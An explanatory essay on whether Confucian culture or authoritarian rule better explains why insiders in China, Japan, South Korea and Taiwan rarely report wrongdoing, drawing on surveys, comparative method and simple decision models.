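# Culture or Regime Type: Why Insiders in East Asia Rarely Report Wrongdoing

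## The question and the four societies compared

Whistleblowing, or reporting, means that a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. Observers commonly hold that few insiders, meaning people who know of wrongdoing through their work, report it in China, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. The usual explanation is cultural. All four societies inherited Confucian teaching about loyalty and deference, and people who take that teaching seriously will hesitate to inform on a boss or colleague. A second explanation applies to China, a one-party state where employees may keep quiet because they fear the authorities. The other three are democracies, so if their insiders also stay silent, the reason must be something other than fear of an authoritarian state, and that reason may apply in China too.

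The claim that insiders in East Asia rarely report wrongdoing needs testing, and the result depends on who reports what to whom. A clerk who tells a manager about padded expenses and an engineer who gives a foreign government proof of a secret state programme are both whistleblowers. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of reporting to be equally common, or people in the two positions to keep silent for the same reasons.

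The engineer's case bears on proposals for international agreements on AI. Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems would want to know whether the others were cheating. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect a forbidden data centre or training run. One is to encourage insiders to come forward by offering rewards, anonymous channels and legal protection. They class it with satellite imagery, among the methods that need no consent from the suspected state, but concede that a determined state could cut its employees off from the inspectors, physically or digitally. How well the method would work in China depends on what would keep Chinese staff silent, because money and a safe channel may help a person who fears punishment but do much less for one who thinks of reporting as betrayal.

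### Who reports, to whom, and about what

Researchers mostly follow Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which defines whistleblowing as the disclosure, by a current or former member of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, may stay anonymous, and may even be an auditor whose job is to report. The definition excludes suggestions for improving a practice that members accept as legitimate.

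Near and Miceli also broke the process into decisions. An observer decides whether the activity is wrong and, if so, whether to report it; the organisation then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. Fear mainly affects the decision to report. Culture can also affect the earlier judgement of whether anything is wrong. An employee who trusts that superiors know best may see no misconduct in what they do, and will then not be counted among people who saw misconduct and kept silent.

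Citizens' complaints differ from insiders' reports. In *Citizens on Patrol*, Su and Ni (2018) studied what they call public whistleblowing in China, in which members of the public report government corruption. Citizens who report a bribe-taking official may run real risks, but they have no colleagues to betray and no career in the official's department to lose. The cultural explanation therefore applies to them weakly, if at all.

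Internal reporting goes to someone inside the organisation, and external reporting goes to a regulator, the press or another outside body. Some early writers counted only external reports as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli included both, arguing that telling anyone may be threatening enough, since it shows that somebody knows about the practice and means to stop it. The difference still matters for loyalty. Park, Rehg and Lee, in *The Influence of Confucian Ethics and Collectivism on Whistleblowing Intentions* (2005), point out that an external report can do more harm to co-workers and the organisation, and so feels more like betrayal, while an internal one gives the organisation a chance to correct the problem without publicity.

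The target of a report also matters. A report against a company often gives the government information it wants, but a report against the state accuses the authorities who would have to receive it, unless courts, newspapers or opposition parties are independent of them. The Chinese word for whistleblower, *chui shao ren*, entered public discussion through a case in which these institutions were not independent. According to *The Promise of Whistleblowing in China* (Li, 2020), the doctor Li Wenliang was among the first to spread word of a SARS-like outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. The authorities accused him of spreading rumours, and the local police withdrew the charge only after he had died of covid-19 and the public had protested. He fits the academic definition of a whistleblower loosely, since he disclosed an outbreak, not misconduct by his hospital.

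### Is reporting low?

The best-known international figures do not show low reporting across East Asia. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries through online panels. Among those who had seen misconduct at work in the past year, 49% in Japan had reported it, compared with 63% in China, 62% in the United States and a median of 72% across all countries. Japan's rate looks low, but China's, which had been 76% in 2020, was about the same as that of the United States, a country not usually described as Confucian or authoritarian.

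These percentages cover 26 kinds of workplace misconduct, and telling a supervisor is a far smaller step than writing to a newspaper. They don't show how many Chinese employees would expose a crime by the state. They also leave out people who never judged that anything was wrong. Only 40% of the Japanese employees had seen misconduct, the lowest share in the survey. Deference does not seem to have dulled their judgement. In a 2024 survey of employees in 16 countries by Britain's Institute of Business Ethics (IBE), the Japanese were the least willing to call any of eight questionable practices acceptable, yet they were also the least likely to raise concerns about misconduct.

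Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency found that whistleblowers brought to light 59% of exposed corporate wrongdoing and internal auditors 38%, according to the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News in *Whistleblowing in Japan* (2022). Reporting by insiders can still be rare, because these percentages exclude wrongdoing that insiders knew about but kept quiet and that never came out.

China's Communist Party discipline commission and state supervisory commission, which publish jointly as 中央纪委国家监委 (2026), counted 3.506 million petitions and reports in the first nine months of 2026, including 847,000 accusations. They opened 800,000 cases and disciplined 680,000 people over the same period. The complaint totals combine insiders with ordinary citizens, so they cannot serve as a rate of whistleblowing, but they do show that people in China report wrongdoing to the authorities. The narrower question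 is why insiders stay silent, especially when a report would go outside the organisation and embarrass the state.

### The cultural explanation

Confucian norms are inherited expectations of deference to superiors, loyalty within relationships and avoidance of open conflict. They come from Confucius's teaching on five relationships: ruler and subject, father and son, husband and wife, old and young, and friends. Park and colleagues describe how later generations extended the family pattern to the workplace, so that a subordinate owes a supervisor something like what a son owes a father. Collectivism, a related idea from psychology, means putting the group's goals and harmony above the individual's. Vertical collectivism, in which people accept rank within the group and submit to authority, gives them an obvious reason to keep quiet about a superior. Horizontal collectivism gives no such obvious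 reason, because people see one another as equals and do not submit easily.

When South Korea passed an anti-corruption law in 2001 with support for employees who disclosed misconduct, opponents used the cultural argument against whistleblowing. Park and colleagues report that these opponents said it suited the individualist societies of the West and would gravely damage harmony in Korean organisations. An insider who believes this does not need the threat of secret police to stay silent, because colleagues will treat a report as treachery and the insider may half agree with them.

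For Japan, the argument also draws on the structure of the large firm. Whistleblower Network News quotes Daisuke Asaoka, a professor of corporate governance, who describes a collectivist community in which everyone from top managers to new graduates shares a common fate, with promotion from within and lifetime employment. A person who expects to spend forty years among the same colleagues has a lot to lose by reporting them. The argument is strong, but partly because of ordinary self-interest. Lifetime employment is an economic arrangement, and an employee with nowhere else to go would have reason to keep quiet whatever their values.

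Writers on China more often point to guanxi, personal ties that carry mutual obligations. A psychological study, *When is the Concealment between Close Colleagues Terminated?* (2020), starts from the premise that Chinese employees may harm the organisation by favouring colleagues with whom they have close guanxi. Such loyalty to particular people can conflict with loyalty to the employer. It gives employees much more reason to shield a friend who takes bribes than to shield a distant ministry.

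Confucian texts can be read as supporting disclosure as well as silence. Park and colleagues recount a dispute over a Hong Kong government pharmacist who disclosed misconduct. Chua and Gould defended the disclosure by citing the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, in which failing to act when righteousness demands it is cowardice. Vinten replied that, in the same book, noble character is tied to filial deference and dutiful sons rarely rebel. The tradition also honoured ministers who told the ruler directly that he was wrong. That model supports speaking up within the hierarchy but offers little support for going to outsiders, so culture is most convincing as an explanation for why insiders rarely report externally. In *Confucian culture and whistle‐blowing by professional accountants*, Hwang, Staley and colleagues (2008) surveyed current and future accountants in a Chinese cultural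 society, and most named a general sense of morality as the chief encouragement to report.

### The regime explanation

Regime type depends on whether citizens can remove their rulers in free elections, and whether courts, a free press and law bind those rulers. Authoritarian deterrence is the silence that follows when people expect the state to detect and punish a disclosure and see no independent court or press to turn to. On this account, Confucian culture does not explain the silence, and Norwegians under the same police and judges would keep quiet too.

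The argument is that an authoritarian state can make reporting futile as well as dangerous. Near and Miceli reasoned that potential whistleblowers weigh whether a report will stop the wrongdoing against what they risk by making it. They cited a survey of American federal employees in which about 80% named effectiveness among their two most important considerations, while about 40% named protection from retaliation (harm done to a person for reporting). If the officials who receive a report answer to the officials it accuses, the insider risks retaliation without stopping the wrongdoing.

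There is some evidence that the danger in China is real. *Blowing the whistle on corruption in the US and China* (2012), by the law firm Clifford Chance, cites 2010 figures from the national prosecution service showing that more than 70% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, from demotion to illegal detention and even killing. Most of these whistleblowers found no effective remedy from the government or the courts.

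But whistleblowers face retaliation in China's neighbours too. South Korean public officials who come forward are often dismissed, according to *Determinants of Whistleblowing Intention*, despite protective laws of 2001 and 2011. Under a democracy, whistleblowers should have a better chance of redress. In Japan, for example, an employee of the camera maker Olympus sued after managers sidelined him for an internal report, and he won in the Supreme Court in 2012. The regime explanation therefore depends less on how often bosses retaliate than on who can stop them and whether the state joins in.

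An explanation based on regime type also has to account for the reports that China's rulers want. Clifford Chance's *Whistleblowing in China* (2022) describes how the government has encouraged whistleblowing. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces to set up systems for protecting whistleblowers, and in 2021 the finance ministry and the market regulator issued rules for rewarding them. A government that pays for reports about dangerous products can still punish someone for reporting its own secrets. If regime type is what matters, Chinese insiders should be fairly willing to report companies and minor officials, but should stop reporting as the wrongdoing gets closer to the leadership.

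### The four societies

**China.** Confucian texts formed the curriculum of the imperial civil service examinations until the exams were abolished in 1905. The Communist Party has held power since 1949. Under Mao Zedong it attacked Confucius as a relic of feudalism, most fiercely in the campaign of 1973–74, but its later leaders have praised Confucian values. The Party allows no rival for national power and controls the courts and the press. Two generations of hostility to Confucius make China an odd choice as the purest example of a Confucian society, although habits of deference may well have outlasted the campaigns.

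**Japan.** The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, supported Confucian schools, and the governments that followed taught schoolchildren filial piety and loyalty to the emperor. Japan had elections and party cabinets before the war, but in practice the military came to dominate the government in the 1930s. Japan's present democracy dates from the American-led occupation after 1945 and the constitution of 1947. Almost everyone now working in Japan has lived only under free elections and independent courts, so memories of dictatorship can hardly explain why employees of Japanese firms stay silent.

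**South Korea.** The Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, made Confucianism the doctrine of the state and carried it deep into family life. Japanese colonial rule followed, and after the division of the peninsula South Korea spent most of the next four decades under authoritarian presidents, several of them backed by the army. Mass protests in June 1987 forced the government to allow a direct presidential election, held that December. Democratic institutions have survived since then, even under strain. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, parliament overturned it within hours and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. But employees in their late fifties or older grew up under dictatorship, and some of their caution may date from then.

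**Taiwan.** Most Taiwanese descend from southern Chinese settlers and share a written language, family customs and the vocabulary of guanxi with the mainland. Japan ruled the island from 1895 to 1945. The Chinese Nationalists retreated there in 1949 after losing the civil war. They kept the island under martial law until 1987 and promoted Confucian teaching while Mao's government was attacking it. Voters elected a whole new legislature in 1992 and chose their president directly for the first time in 1996. Taiwan is the democracy closest to China in culture, which makes it the most useful one to compare with China, but the Ethics & Compliance Initiative did not include it in its survey of 42 countries.

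## What a comparison of similar cultures can show

Taiwan and China differ in more than their form of government, so a difference in how often insiders report wrongdoing would not by itself prove that the form of government caused it. The strength of the evidence would depend on how similar the two societies are in other ways and on which other societies researchers include in the comparison.

### The most-similar comparison

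In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill explained the ideal comparison by asking whether tariffs make a country rich. Suppose two nations have the same natural advantages, the same kind of people, and the same habits, opinions and laws, except that one protects its industries with a tariff. If that nation is richer, the tariff must be the reason. Mill called this the method of difference. For whistleblowing, the method would require two societies alike in everything except whether voters can remove their rulers. Any gap in reporting would then come from the regime.

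Mill thought it absurd to expect to find two nations that differ only in their trade policy. Nations alike in everything else would have the same trade policy too, because differences in law are "effects of pre-existing causes". Whatever led one country to adopt a tariff may also have made it rich. Similarly, whatever made Taiwan a democracy may also have made its people more willing to speak up.

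Political scientists have often used a looser standard than Mill's. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, considered Mill's too exacting and recommended comparing countries that share many important characteristics but differ in the one under study. In this most-similar comparison, the shared characteristics act as rough controls. If people in Japan and China defer to superiors equally, deference alone cannot explain why insiders report in one country and keep quiet in the other. Lijphart mentioned divided Germany, where a democratic and a totalitarian state grew out of the same culture and history. China and Taiwan resemble that case, although Japanese rule had already separated them for fifty years.

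A comparison within East Asia can hold culture roughly constant, but it cannot measure the effect of culture. Measuring that effect requires a second comparison, between democracies with and without a Confucian inheritance. Together, the two comparisons make a table with four cells. The entries give the level of reporting that each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the differences. "Autocracy" means a state whose rulers the voters cannot remove.

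| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| **No Confucian inheritance** | United States, Norway. Culture: high. Regime: high. | Belarus, Cuba. Culture: high. Regime: low. |
| **Confucian inheritance** | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan. Culture: low. Regime: high. | China. Culture: low. Regime: low. |

Both explanations predict low reporting in China, so finding it there does not help researchers distinguish between them. The predictions differ only for Confucian democracies and for autocracies outside the Confucian world.

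Silence in Japan proves that insiders can be silent without an autocracy, but not that autocracy adds nothing in China. People who favour the cultural explanation sometimes argue that because Japanese insiders are silent too, fear of the state cannot be what silences the Chinese. They are using a different kind of inference, which Mill called the method of agreement, by looking for the cause in what two silent societies have in common. Mill objected that one effect can have several causes. A Japanese employee may keep quiet because they expect to spend forty years with the same colleagues, and a Chinese employee because they fear the police.

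### What an insider weighs

A simple model of the insider's decision helps to show where culture and regime come in. An insider reports if

p × G + R > S + q × L

G is the value the insider places on stopping the wrongdoing, and p is the chance that a report will stop it, so p × G is the expected good done. R is any reward. S is the social harm to the insider, including ostracism and the feeling of having betrayed colleagues. q is the probability of punishment, and L is its severity.

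The punishment term follows the economist Gary Becker, who in the 1960s explained crime as a rational choice that depends on the risk of detection and the size of the penalty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) uses Becker's theory to argue that good laws can make reporting a crime more rational than staying involved in it. Authoritarian deterrence makes reporting the less rational choice, because the state may treat the disclosure itself as the crime.

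Culture mainly affects S, though it can also lower G by making the practice seem less wrong. The regime mainly affects p, q and L, because it determines whether anyone independent will act on the report and whether a court will protect the person who made it. Either kind of government can raise R.

The two kinds of cost affect the decision differently, as an invented example shows. If G is 100, p is 50%, q is 20% and L is 100, the expected good is 50 and the expected punishment is 20. With no reward, an insider with a social cost of 20 reports, because 50 is more than 40. If the social cost rises to 35, as it might under Confucian norms, the insider keeps quiet, but would report for any reward over 5. In an autocracy where p is 10%, q is 50% and L is 200, the expected good for the same insider falls to 10 and the total cost rises to 135, so the reward would have to exceed 125. Without a reward,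 this insider would keep quiet even if there were no social cost, because the expected punishment of 100 would still outweigh the expected good.

Public judgement can also encourage reporting. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which managers of pretend firms could break the law to enrich themselves and their employees at the expense of other participants, who played the public. Employees could report the manager at some cost to themselves. In some sessions they earned a reward that more than covered this cost, and in some the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. Rewards raised reporting. Expecting to be judged by the public lowered reporting when the public did not know how much the fraud had cost them, but raised it when they knew. How much an insider fears disapproval thus depends partly on what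 outsiders know about the harm.

Nor do culture and regime keep strictly to their own terms in the formula. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models a hospital in Britain's National Health Service where support from colleagues makes managers more likely to uphold a report. Colleagues who testify expose their own conduct to scrutiny, so they may stay silent even when they believe the whistleblower. An insider in this model reports only if the chance of success is greater than

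(P + c) / (B + P)

where B is the benefit if managers uphold the report, c the personal cost of making it, and P the punishment if they reject it. With invented values of 10 for B, 2 for c and 6 for P, the insider needs a chance above 50%. A law that cut P to 2 would lower the threshold to 33%, but it would not make colleagues any readier to testify. Ercole concludes that protecting whistleblowers can produce more reports without producing more upheld ones. Confucian loyalty might make colleagues still less willing to back a report, and would then lower p as well as raise S. Yet the British model produces silence from self-interest alone, so colleagues who close ranks in Tokyo or Shanghai are not proof of a cultural cause.

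The chance of success and the risk of punishment are also linked. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* analyses a game in which a wrongdoer can threaten a potential informant. If the authorities step in whenever someone informs, the wrongdoer can tell that someone did and can aim the threats better. The paper finds that authorities who respond too readily to information can stop people from informing.

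Not all insiders calculate like this, and someone who reports from a sense of duty may give little weight to punishment or reward. Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, built rival psychological theories of whistleblowers' motives into a model of regulation and found that the best policy depends on which theory is right. The formula is still useful for sorting the evidence because it separates fear of what colleagues will think from fear of what the state will do.

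### A worked example

Suppose that in a non-Confucian democracy, 40% of insiders who learn of a certain kind of wrongdoing report it outside the organisation, compared with 30% in a Confucian democracy and 10% in a Confucian autocracy. These figures are invented.

Regime type seems to matter more than culture, whether the gaps are measured as differences or as ratios. The culture gap, between the two democracies, is 40 − 30 = 10 points. The regime gap, between the two Confucian societies, is 30 − 10 = 20 points. As ratios, the reporting rate in the Confucian democracy is 75% (30/40) of the rate in the other democracy, and the rate in the Confucian autocracy is 33% (10/30) of the rate in the Confucian democracy.

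But these gaps describe the effect of culture only among democracies and the effect of the regime only among Confucian societies. To test whether the two interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, we also need the fourth cell, a non-Confucian autocracy. We can't infer its figure from the other three, because they are compatible with very different values for it.

| Invented rate in the non-Confucian autocracy | Culture gap between autocracies | Regime gap between non-Confucian societies |
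|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points | 30 points |
| 13.3% | 3.3 points | 26.7 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 40% | 30 points | 0 points |

If the fourth figure is 20%, the two effects add up, and neither depends on the other. If it is 10%, autocracy silences people so thoroughly that culture makes no further difference, as with the insider whose expected punishment outweighed everything else. If it is 40%, autocracy silences only people with a Confucian inheritance, perhaps because they have learned to obey the authorities as well as fear them. In all three cases, someone who had seen only the first three figures would have attributed two-thirds of the 30-point fall to the regime.

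Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. At 13.3%, autocracy cuts reporting to a third in both kinds of society, so there is no interaction in the ratios, but there is one in percentage points because the gaps differ.

Real rates can differ greatly from the invented ones. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey, the culture gap between the United States and Japan is 13 points, and the regime gap between Japan and China is minus 14, because Chinese employees reported more than Japanese employees. This is evidence against the claim that autocracy silences people about everything, but few of these reports can have threatened the state.

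### What could mislead the comparison

Lijphart summed up the weakness of comparing countries as "many variables, small number of cases". China is the only autocracy of the four, so anything peculiar to China will look like an effect of its regime. Lijphart also warned against rejecting a hypothesis because of a single contrary case. Frequent reporting in Taiwan would weaken the cultural explanation without refuting it, since Confucian norms might still make silence more likely. One remedy is to add cases, and another is to compare individuals, treating nationality as one attribute alongside age, occupation and the strength of a person's norms.

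Wealth is one confounder, a difference that could by itself produce a gap in reporting. Income per head in China is less than half that of the other three. Poorer employees may be less able to survive losing a job but more tempted by a reward, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Employment also differs. Japan has lifetime careers, many Taiwanese work in small family businesses, and in China the employer is often the state.

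Legal tradition matters most in the comparison between Confucian and Western democracies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have legal codes with strong German influence, while the United States inherited English common law and pays some whistleblowers large rewards. Butler and colleagues cite a study of American corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in which employees brought 41% of the frauds to light in sectors where the federal False Claims Act let them claim a reward, and 14% in other sectors. The sectors may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large within one country is a reason not to treat every difference between America and Japan as cultural.

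The four societies may also share less culture than their history suggests. Liu, Meng and Wang (2014), in *Confucianism and preferences*, reminded people in China and Taiwan of Confucianism before testing how they made decisions. The Chinese participants became more willing to take risks and more impatient, while the Taiwanese became less inclined to favour immediate rewards and tended to be more trustworthy. Liu and colleagues interpret the Chinese results as a sign that the reminder made people less accepting of Confucian values. The experiment suggests that the same tradition now means different things on the two sides of the Taiwan Strait, although it did not involve whistleblowing.

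Decades of communist rule may have weakened Confucian norms in China. If so, a comparison with Taiwan will understate the effect of the Chinese regime, because some insiders will report wrongdoing that stronger norms would have kept them quiet about under the same government. But Mao's campaigns also pressed people to denounce colleagues and relatives. Memories of that could make informing more shameful in China, and researchers would then mistake a lasting change in culture for fear of the present government. They can at least measure how far norms differ by asking people in China and Taiwan the same survey questions about authority.

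Mill's objection about pre-existing causes has modern support. Gorodnichenko and Roland (2015), in *Culture, Institutions and Democratization*, found that countries with individualist cultures tended to become democracies earlier than collectivist ones, even after allowing for other known influences. Some of democracy's apparent effect on reporting could therefore come from the culture that helped to produce democracy. The problem is smaller for Japan, where an American-led occupation set up the present institutions. Democracy can also shape culture. Besley and Persson, in *Democratic Values and Institutions*, cite evidence that living under democracy raises support for it. If the Taiwanese have learned to challenge officials through elections, their weaker deference is partly a result of the regime, and a researcher who adjusts for deference will remove some of the regime's effect on reporting.

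A comparison also has to cover similar kinds of wrongdoing. If the Japanese cases involve false accounts and the Chinese cases involve state secrets, a difference in reporting may be due to the offence rather than the country. Even for similar offences, nobody can calculate the proportion of insiders who report without knowing how many kept quiet, so researchers use surveys and experiments despite their artificial settings.

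### Before and after democracy, and Hong Kong

Lijphart thought that comparing one country at two dates generally controls for other differences better than comparing two similar countries at one date. South Korea and Taiwan can each be compared before and after democratisation. Inherited norms usually change slowly, so a sharp rise in reporting soon after democratisation would support the regime explanation. A slow rise as younger employees replaced older ones would be harder to interpret, because the younger generation grew up with different schools and more money as well as free elections.

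Reporting can also change over time for reasons other than democratisation, and comparison with a neighbouring country can help to account for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reporting rate in South Korea rose from 10% to 25% between 1985 and 1995, while in Japan, already a democracy, it rose from 28% to 33%. Subtracting Japan's 5-point rise from South Korea's 15-point rise leaves 10 points that democracy might explain. This assumes that without democratisation the rate in South Korea would have risen by as much as Japan's, which is doubtful because South Korea's economy was growing much faster.

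The timing of reforms can also separate the effect of elections from that of legal protection, which determines whether dismissed whistleblowers can get their jobs back and whether an independent body will investigate their reports. South Korea elected its president directly in 1987 but did not pass its anti-corruption law until 2001. A rise in reporting in the late 1980s would point to elections and the freedoms that came with them, while a rise that began after 2001 would point to the law.

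Hong Kong offers another way to separate culture from regime type. It is a mostly Chinese society that Britain governed until 1997, and its people have never chosen their leader by universal suffrage. Yet it had independent courts, a lively press and, from 1974, an anti-corruption commission with power to investigate government officials. If its insiders reported corruption about as readily as people in Taiwan after democratisation, that would suggest that legal protection matters more than elections and that Chinese culture is a weak obstacle. The commission's records could be used to check this. However, Hong Kong is an imperfect match for the mainland because of its wealth, its common-law courts and the many residents who had fled communist rule.

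Since 2020 Hong Kong has also offered a comparison in the opposite direction. Beijing imposed a national security law that year, and in 2021 the newspaper *Apple Daily* closed after the police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its assets. The anti-corruption commission kept operating. If reports of bribery held steady while disclosures about the government nearly stopped, the change would show how law can protect people who report bribery even while the state frightens those who might expose the government.

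A statute alone is a poor measure of how well whistleblowers are protected. Apaza and Chang (2017), in *Whistleblowing in the World*, cite American research in which 69% of whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire. They hold that legal protection, retaliation, press coverage and documentary evidence have similar effects in countries with different cultures. Their own cases, from Peru, South Korea, Thailand and the United States, fit that view, but all four were successful reports that ended with prominent people being punished, and such cases offer little evidence about what kept other insiders silent.

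### Findings that would favour each explanation

The cultural explanation would be best supported if insiders in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were about as reluctant as insiders in China to report the same offence to the same kind of outsider, and much more reluctant than insiders in other rich democracies with similar laws. Reporting should also have changed little when South Korea and Taiwan democratised. Within each society, people with stronger Confucian norms should be less willing to report, even when they can do so safely and anonymously. Insiders who stay silent should mention loyalty or shame more often than punishment.

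If regime type matters more than culture, the gap in reporting between Chinese insiders and their neighbours should be large only when the state is responsible for the wrongdoing. Reporting should have risen after democratisation or legal reform, before a new generation grew up. Anonymity and a trustworthy recipient should greatly increase reporting in China, and people who kept quiet should say that they feared punishment or thought a report would change nothing.

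Culture and regime type could both matter, in which case willingness to report would be lower in Confucian democracies than in Western ones, and lower still in China. Evidence that the two interact would come from individuals as well as countries. If strong Confucian norms reduced willingness to report in Taiwan but made no difference among Chinese insiders who knew a state secret, those insiders would be staying silent out of fear, though culture might have kept them silent otherwise. Weakening the norms would not lead them to report, and if the fear were removed, only those whose loyalties allowed it would do so.

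## Surveys of social norms: how alike are the four societies?

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are good comparisons for China only if people there hold norms similar to those in China. Their history makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. A more direct test is to ask people in each society the same questions about authority, family and the group. The political scientist Tianjian Shi did this most thoroughly for China and Taiwan. In *The Cultural Logic of Politics in Mainland China and Taiwan* (2014), Shi used surveys from both to argue that norms can outlast a change of political system and influence people in similar ways under either system.

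### Shi's two norms

Shi called the first norm orientation toward authority. People with a hierarchical orientation see those above them as guardians whom they may plead with but should not oppose, while people with a reciprocal orientation believe that authority depends on the consent of the governed. The second norm, definition of self-interest, is about whose interests people count as their own. People with what Shi called an idiocentric definition put themselves first, while those with an allocentric definition see themselves as part of a group and give its interests priority. The first norm is close to Confucian deference and the second to collectivism.

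The chapter *Measuring Cultural Norms in Mainland China and Taiwan* lists the three statements used to measure each norm. Interviewers asked people how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each statement.

| Norm | Statement, shortened |
|---|---|
| Orientation toward authority | In a conflict, we should ask senior people to uphold justice. |
| | Children should do what their parents ask, even if it is unreasonable. |
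| | A husband should persuade his wife to obey his mother, even if his mother is in the wrong. |
| Definition of self-interest | People should not insist on an opinion if those around them disagree. |
| | Competition between local interest groups harms everyone. |
| | The state is a big machine and the individual only a small cog. |

The statements about authority do not mention politics, so Shi could test whether people who defer to parents and elders also defer to the government. If he had asked about obeying officials, the answers might have reflected how those officials behave.

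### What Shi found in China and Taiwan

Shi's teams surveyed mainland China and Taiwan in 1993 and 2002, and the mainland again in 2008. Only minorities in both societies rejected the traditional statements. In the 1993 mainland survey, for example, 16.6% disagreed that people should turn to their seniors in a conflict. The minorities were larger in Taiwan, but Shi described the differences as small, even though Taiwan's income per head was about seven times the mainland's in 2002.

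He also checked whether the questions measured the same thing in both places, using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether people's answers group together as a theory predicts. The six answers formed the two expected groups in all four surveys from 1993 and 2002. The combined data scored 0.048 on a standard measure of error, where 0.05 or less counts as a good fit. This makes it reasonable to compare the two societies with these questions, but it doesn't show that people in both hold the norms equally strongly.

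Shi had a theory of why norms should change slowly. In *Political Culture Theory and Regime Stability*, he distinguished them from attitudes, which are opinions about particular people or institutions. A student who has learned to respect teachers may come to despise one bad teacher and still believe that students should respect teachers. Events can therefore change people's attitudes without changing their norms. Other people also help to keep norms in place by gossiping about those who break them, snubbing them and finally excluding them, and someone who has fully absorbed a norm feels ashamed of breaking it even when nobody is watching.

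Between 1993 and 2002, Taiwan elected its president for the first time and then voted the ruling party out, while China's economy was transformed. If institutions or wealth quickly reshaped norms, people in both places should have moved away from tradition. Answers to some questions did shift that way, but the largest shift in each place was toward tradition. On the mainland, the share who disagreed that children should obey unreasonable parents fell by 17 percentage points, and in Taiwan, the share who rejected yielding to the opinion of those around them fell by 12.7.

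### How the norms affect behaviour

Shi reported in the book's *Introduction* that in both Taiwan and mainland China, people with traditional norms were more likely to trust the government and to think of democracy as rule by benevolent guardians. He also found that living under elections had not made the Taiwanese more likely to define democracy by them. In *The Impact of Culture on Understandings of Democracy*, he reported that when interviewers asked what democracy meant, 9.3% in Taiwan mentioned elections or limits on power, compared with 10.2% on the mainland.

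Complaining about officials is closer to whistleblowing than trust in government is, but Shi studied complaints only on the mainland, because Taiwanese voters have other ways to make themselves heard. In *Cultural Impacts on Political Participation*, he examined whether people with a problem the government could solve had done anything about it. The possible actions ranged from asking a superior for help to striking and demonstrating, and included writing letters that exposed officials' misconduct. In 1993, people with the most individual-centred norms were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have acted than people with the most group-centred norms. The gap was about the same in 2002.

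Deference had the opposite effect. In 1993 it made no difference to whether people acted, but by 2002 the most deferential people were 20.7 points more likely to have acted than the least deferential. Shi argues that people who see officials as guardians expect a lot from them and feel entitled to remind them of their duty. They resemble the Confucian minister who tells the ruler he is wrong.

If the same holds for insiders, the cultural explanation combines two conflicting norms. Loyalty to the group discourages reporting, while deference may encourage reporting up the hierarchy. A deferential employee might willingly tell headquarters about a corrupt manager but never consider telling a newspaper. But most people in Shi's surveys were citizens seeking help with their own problems, so the evidence for insiders is indirect.

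His interviews suggest that fear was not the only thing that restrained people. He spoke to workers in the north-eastern city of Shenyang who had lost their jobs in state enterprise reforms. Several believed that harassing their former bosses would bring results and carry little risk, but most of those who had held back said it would have been wrong. In the surveys, people who reported more political fear were more likely to have acted, perhaps because complaining had taught them to be afraid. Most of the grievances were also ones the authorities were used to hearing, and neither the interviews nor the surveys show how people would behave if they knew a state secret.

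Shi also interviewed factory workers in Beijing during the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, after the government had withheld information about the disease. Some blamed the government for protecting itself. Others defended the secrecy, and one argued that an early announcement could have scared off foreign investors over a false alarm. Workers who reason like this would not see a cover-up as wrongdoing, so neither a reward nor a safe channel would lead them to report it.

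### Objections to Shi's measures and conclusions

None of the six statements mentions an employer or a colleague, and someone who would obey an unreasonable mother might still report an unreasonable boss. Agreeing with any of the six also counts as traditional, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. If people with little schooling do this more, it would have made the mainland look more traditional, since its population averaged less than six years of education in 1993.

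Shi grouped people who gave no answer with those who agreed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of those who answer a question reject the traditional statement in both societies, but 20% of mainlanders and 5% of Taiwanese don't answer. Shi's method would show 24% rejecting it on the mainland and 28.5% in Taiwan, a gap of 4.5 points where none exists. Differences in non-response can be this large. Wu and Xiao (2021), in *Comparison of the Democratic Concepts of the People in Mainland China and Taiwan*, used later surveys in which 21% to 25% of mainlanders gave no valid answer to questions about democracy, compared with 3% to 7% of Taiwanese. The true differences may therefore be even smaller than Shi reported.

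Whether mainlanders answer honestly is a separate problem. Shi employed retired schoolteachers as interviewers because people trusted them, and he avoided sensitive questions about national leaders. In 1993 he also invited people to write in with comments on the interviewers. More than 1,500 did, and over 1,000 of them enclosed a further letter about problems in their area, often asking him to pass it to a higher authority. People too frightened to answer a survey honestly are unlikely to have written such letters. Huang, Intawan and Nicholson (*In Government We Trust*) used a test of automatic associations, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire. They found that people in China do trust the government intuitively, but that this trust is unrelated to the trust they report in surveys. This is a reason for caution about survey answers on politics, but less so for family questions, such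 as those about mothers-in-law.

Shi's argument is weakest where it infers from the stability of norms that they don't depend on institutions. Nine years is a short time, and people learn many of their norms as children. Every Taiwanese adult interviewed in 2002 was born before martial law ended in 1987. Both societies had lived under authoritarian governments for decades, so similar institutions could have helped produce the similar norms. A better test would compare people who grew up in democratic Taiwan with mainlanders of the same age.

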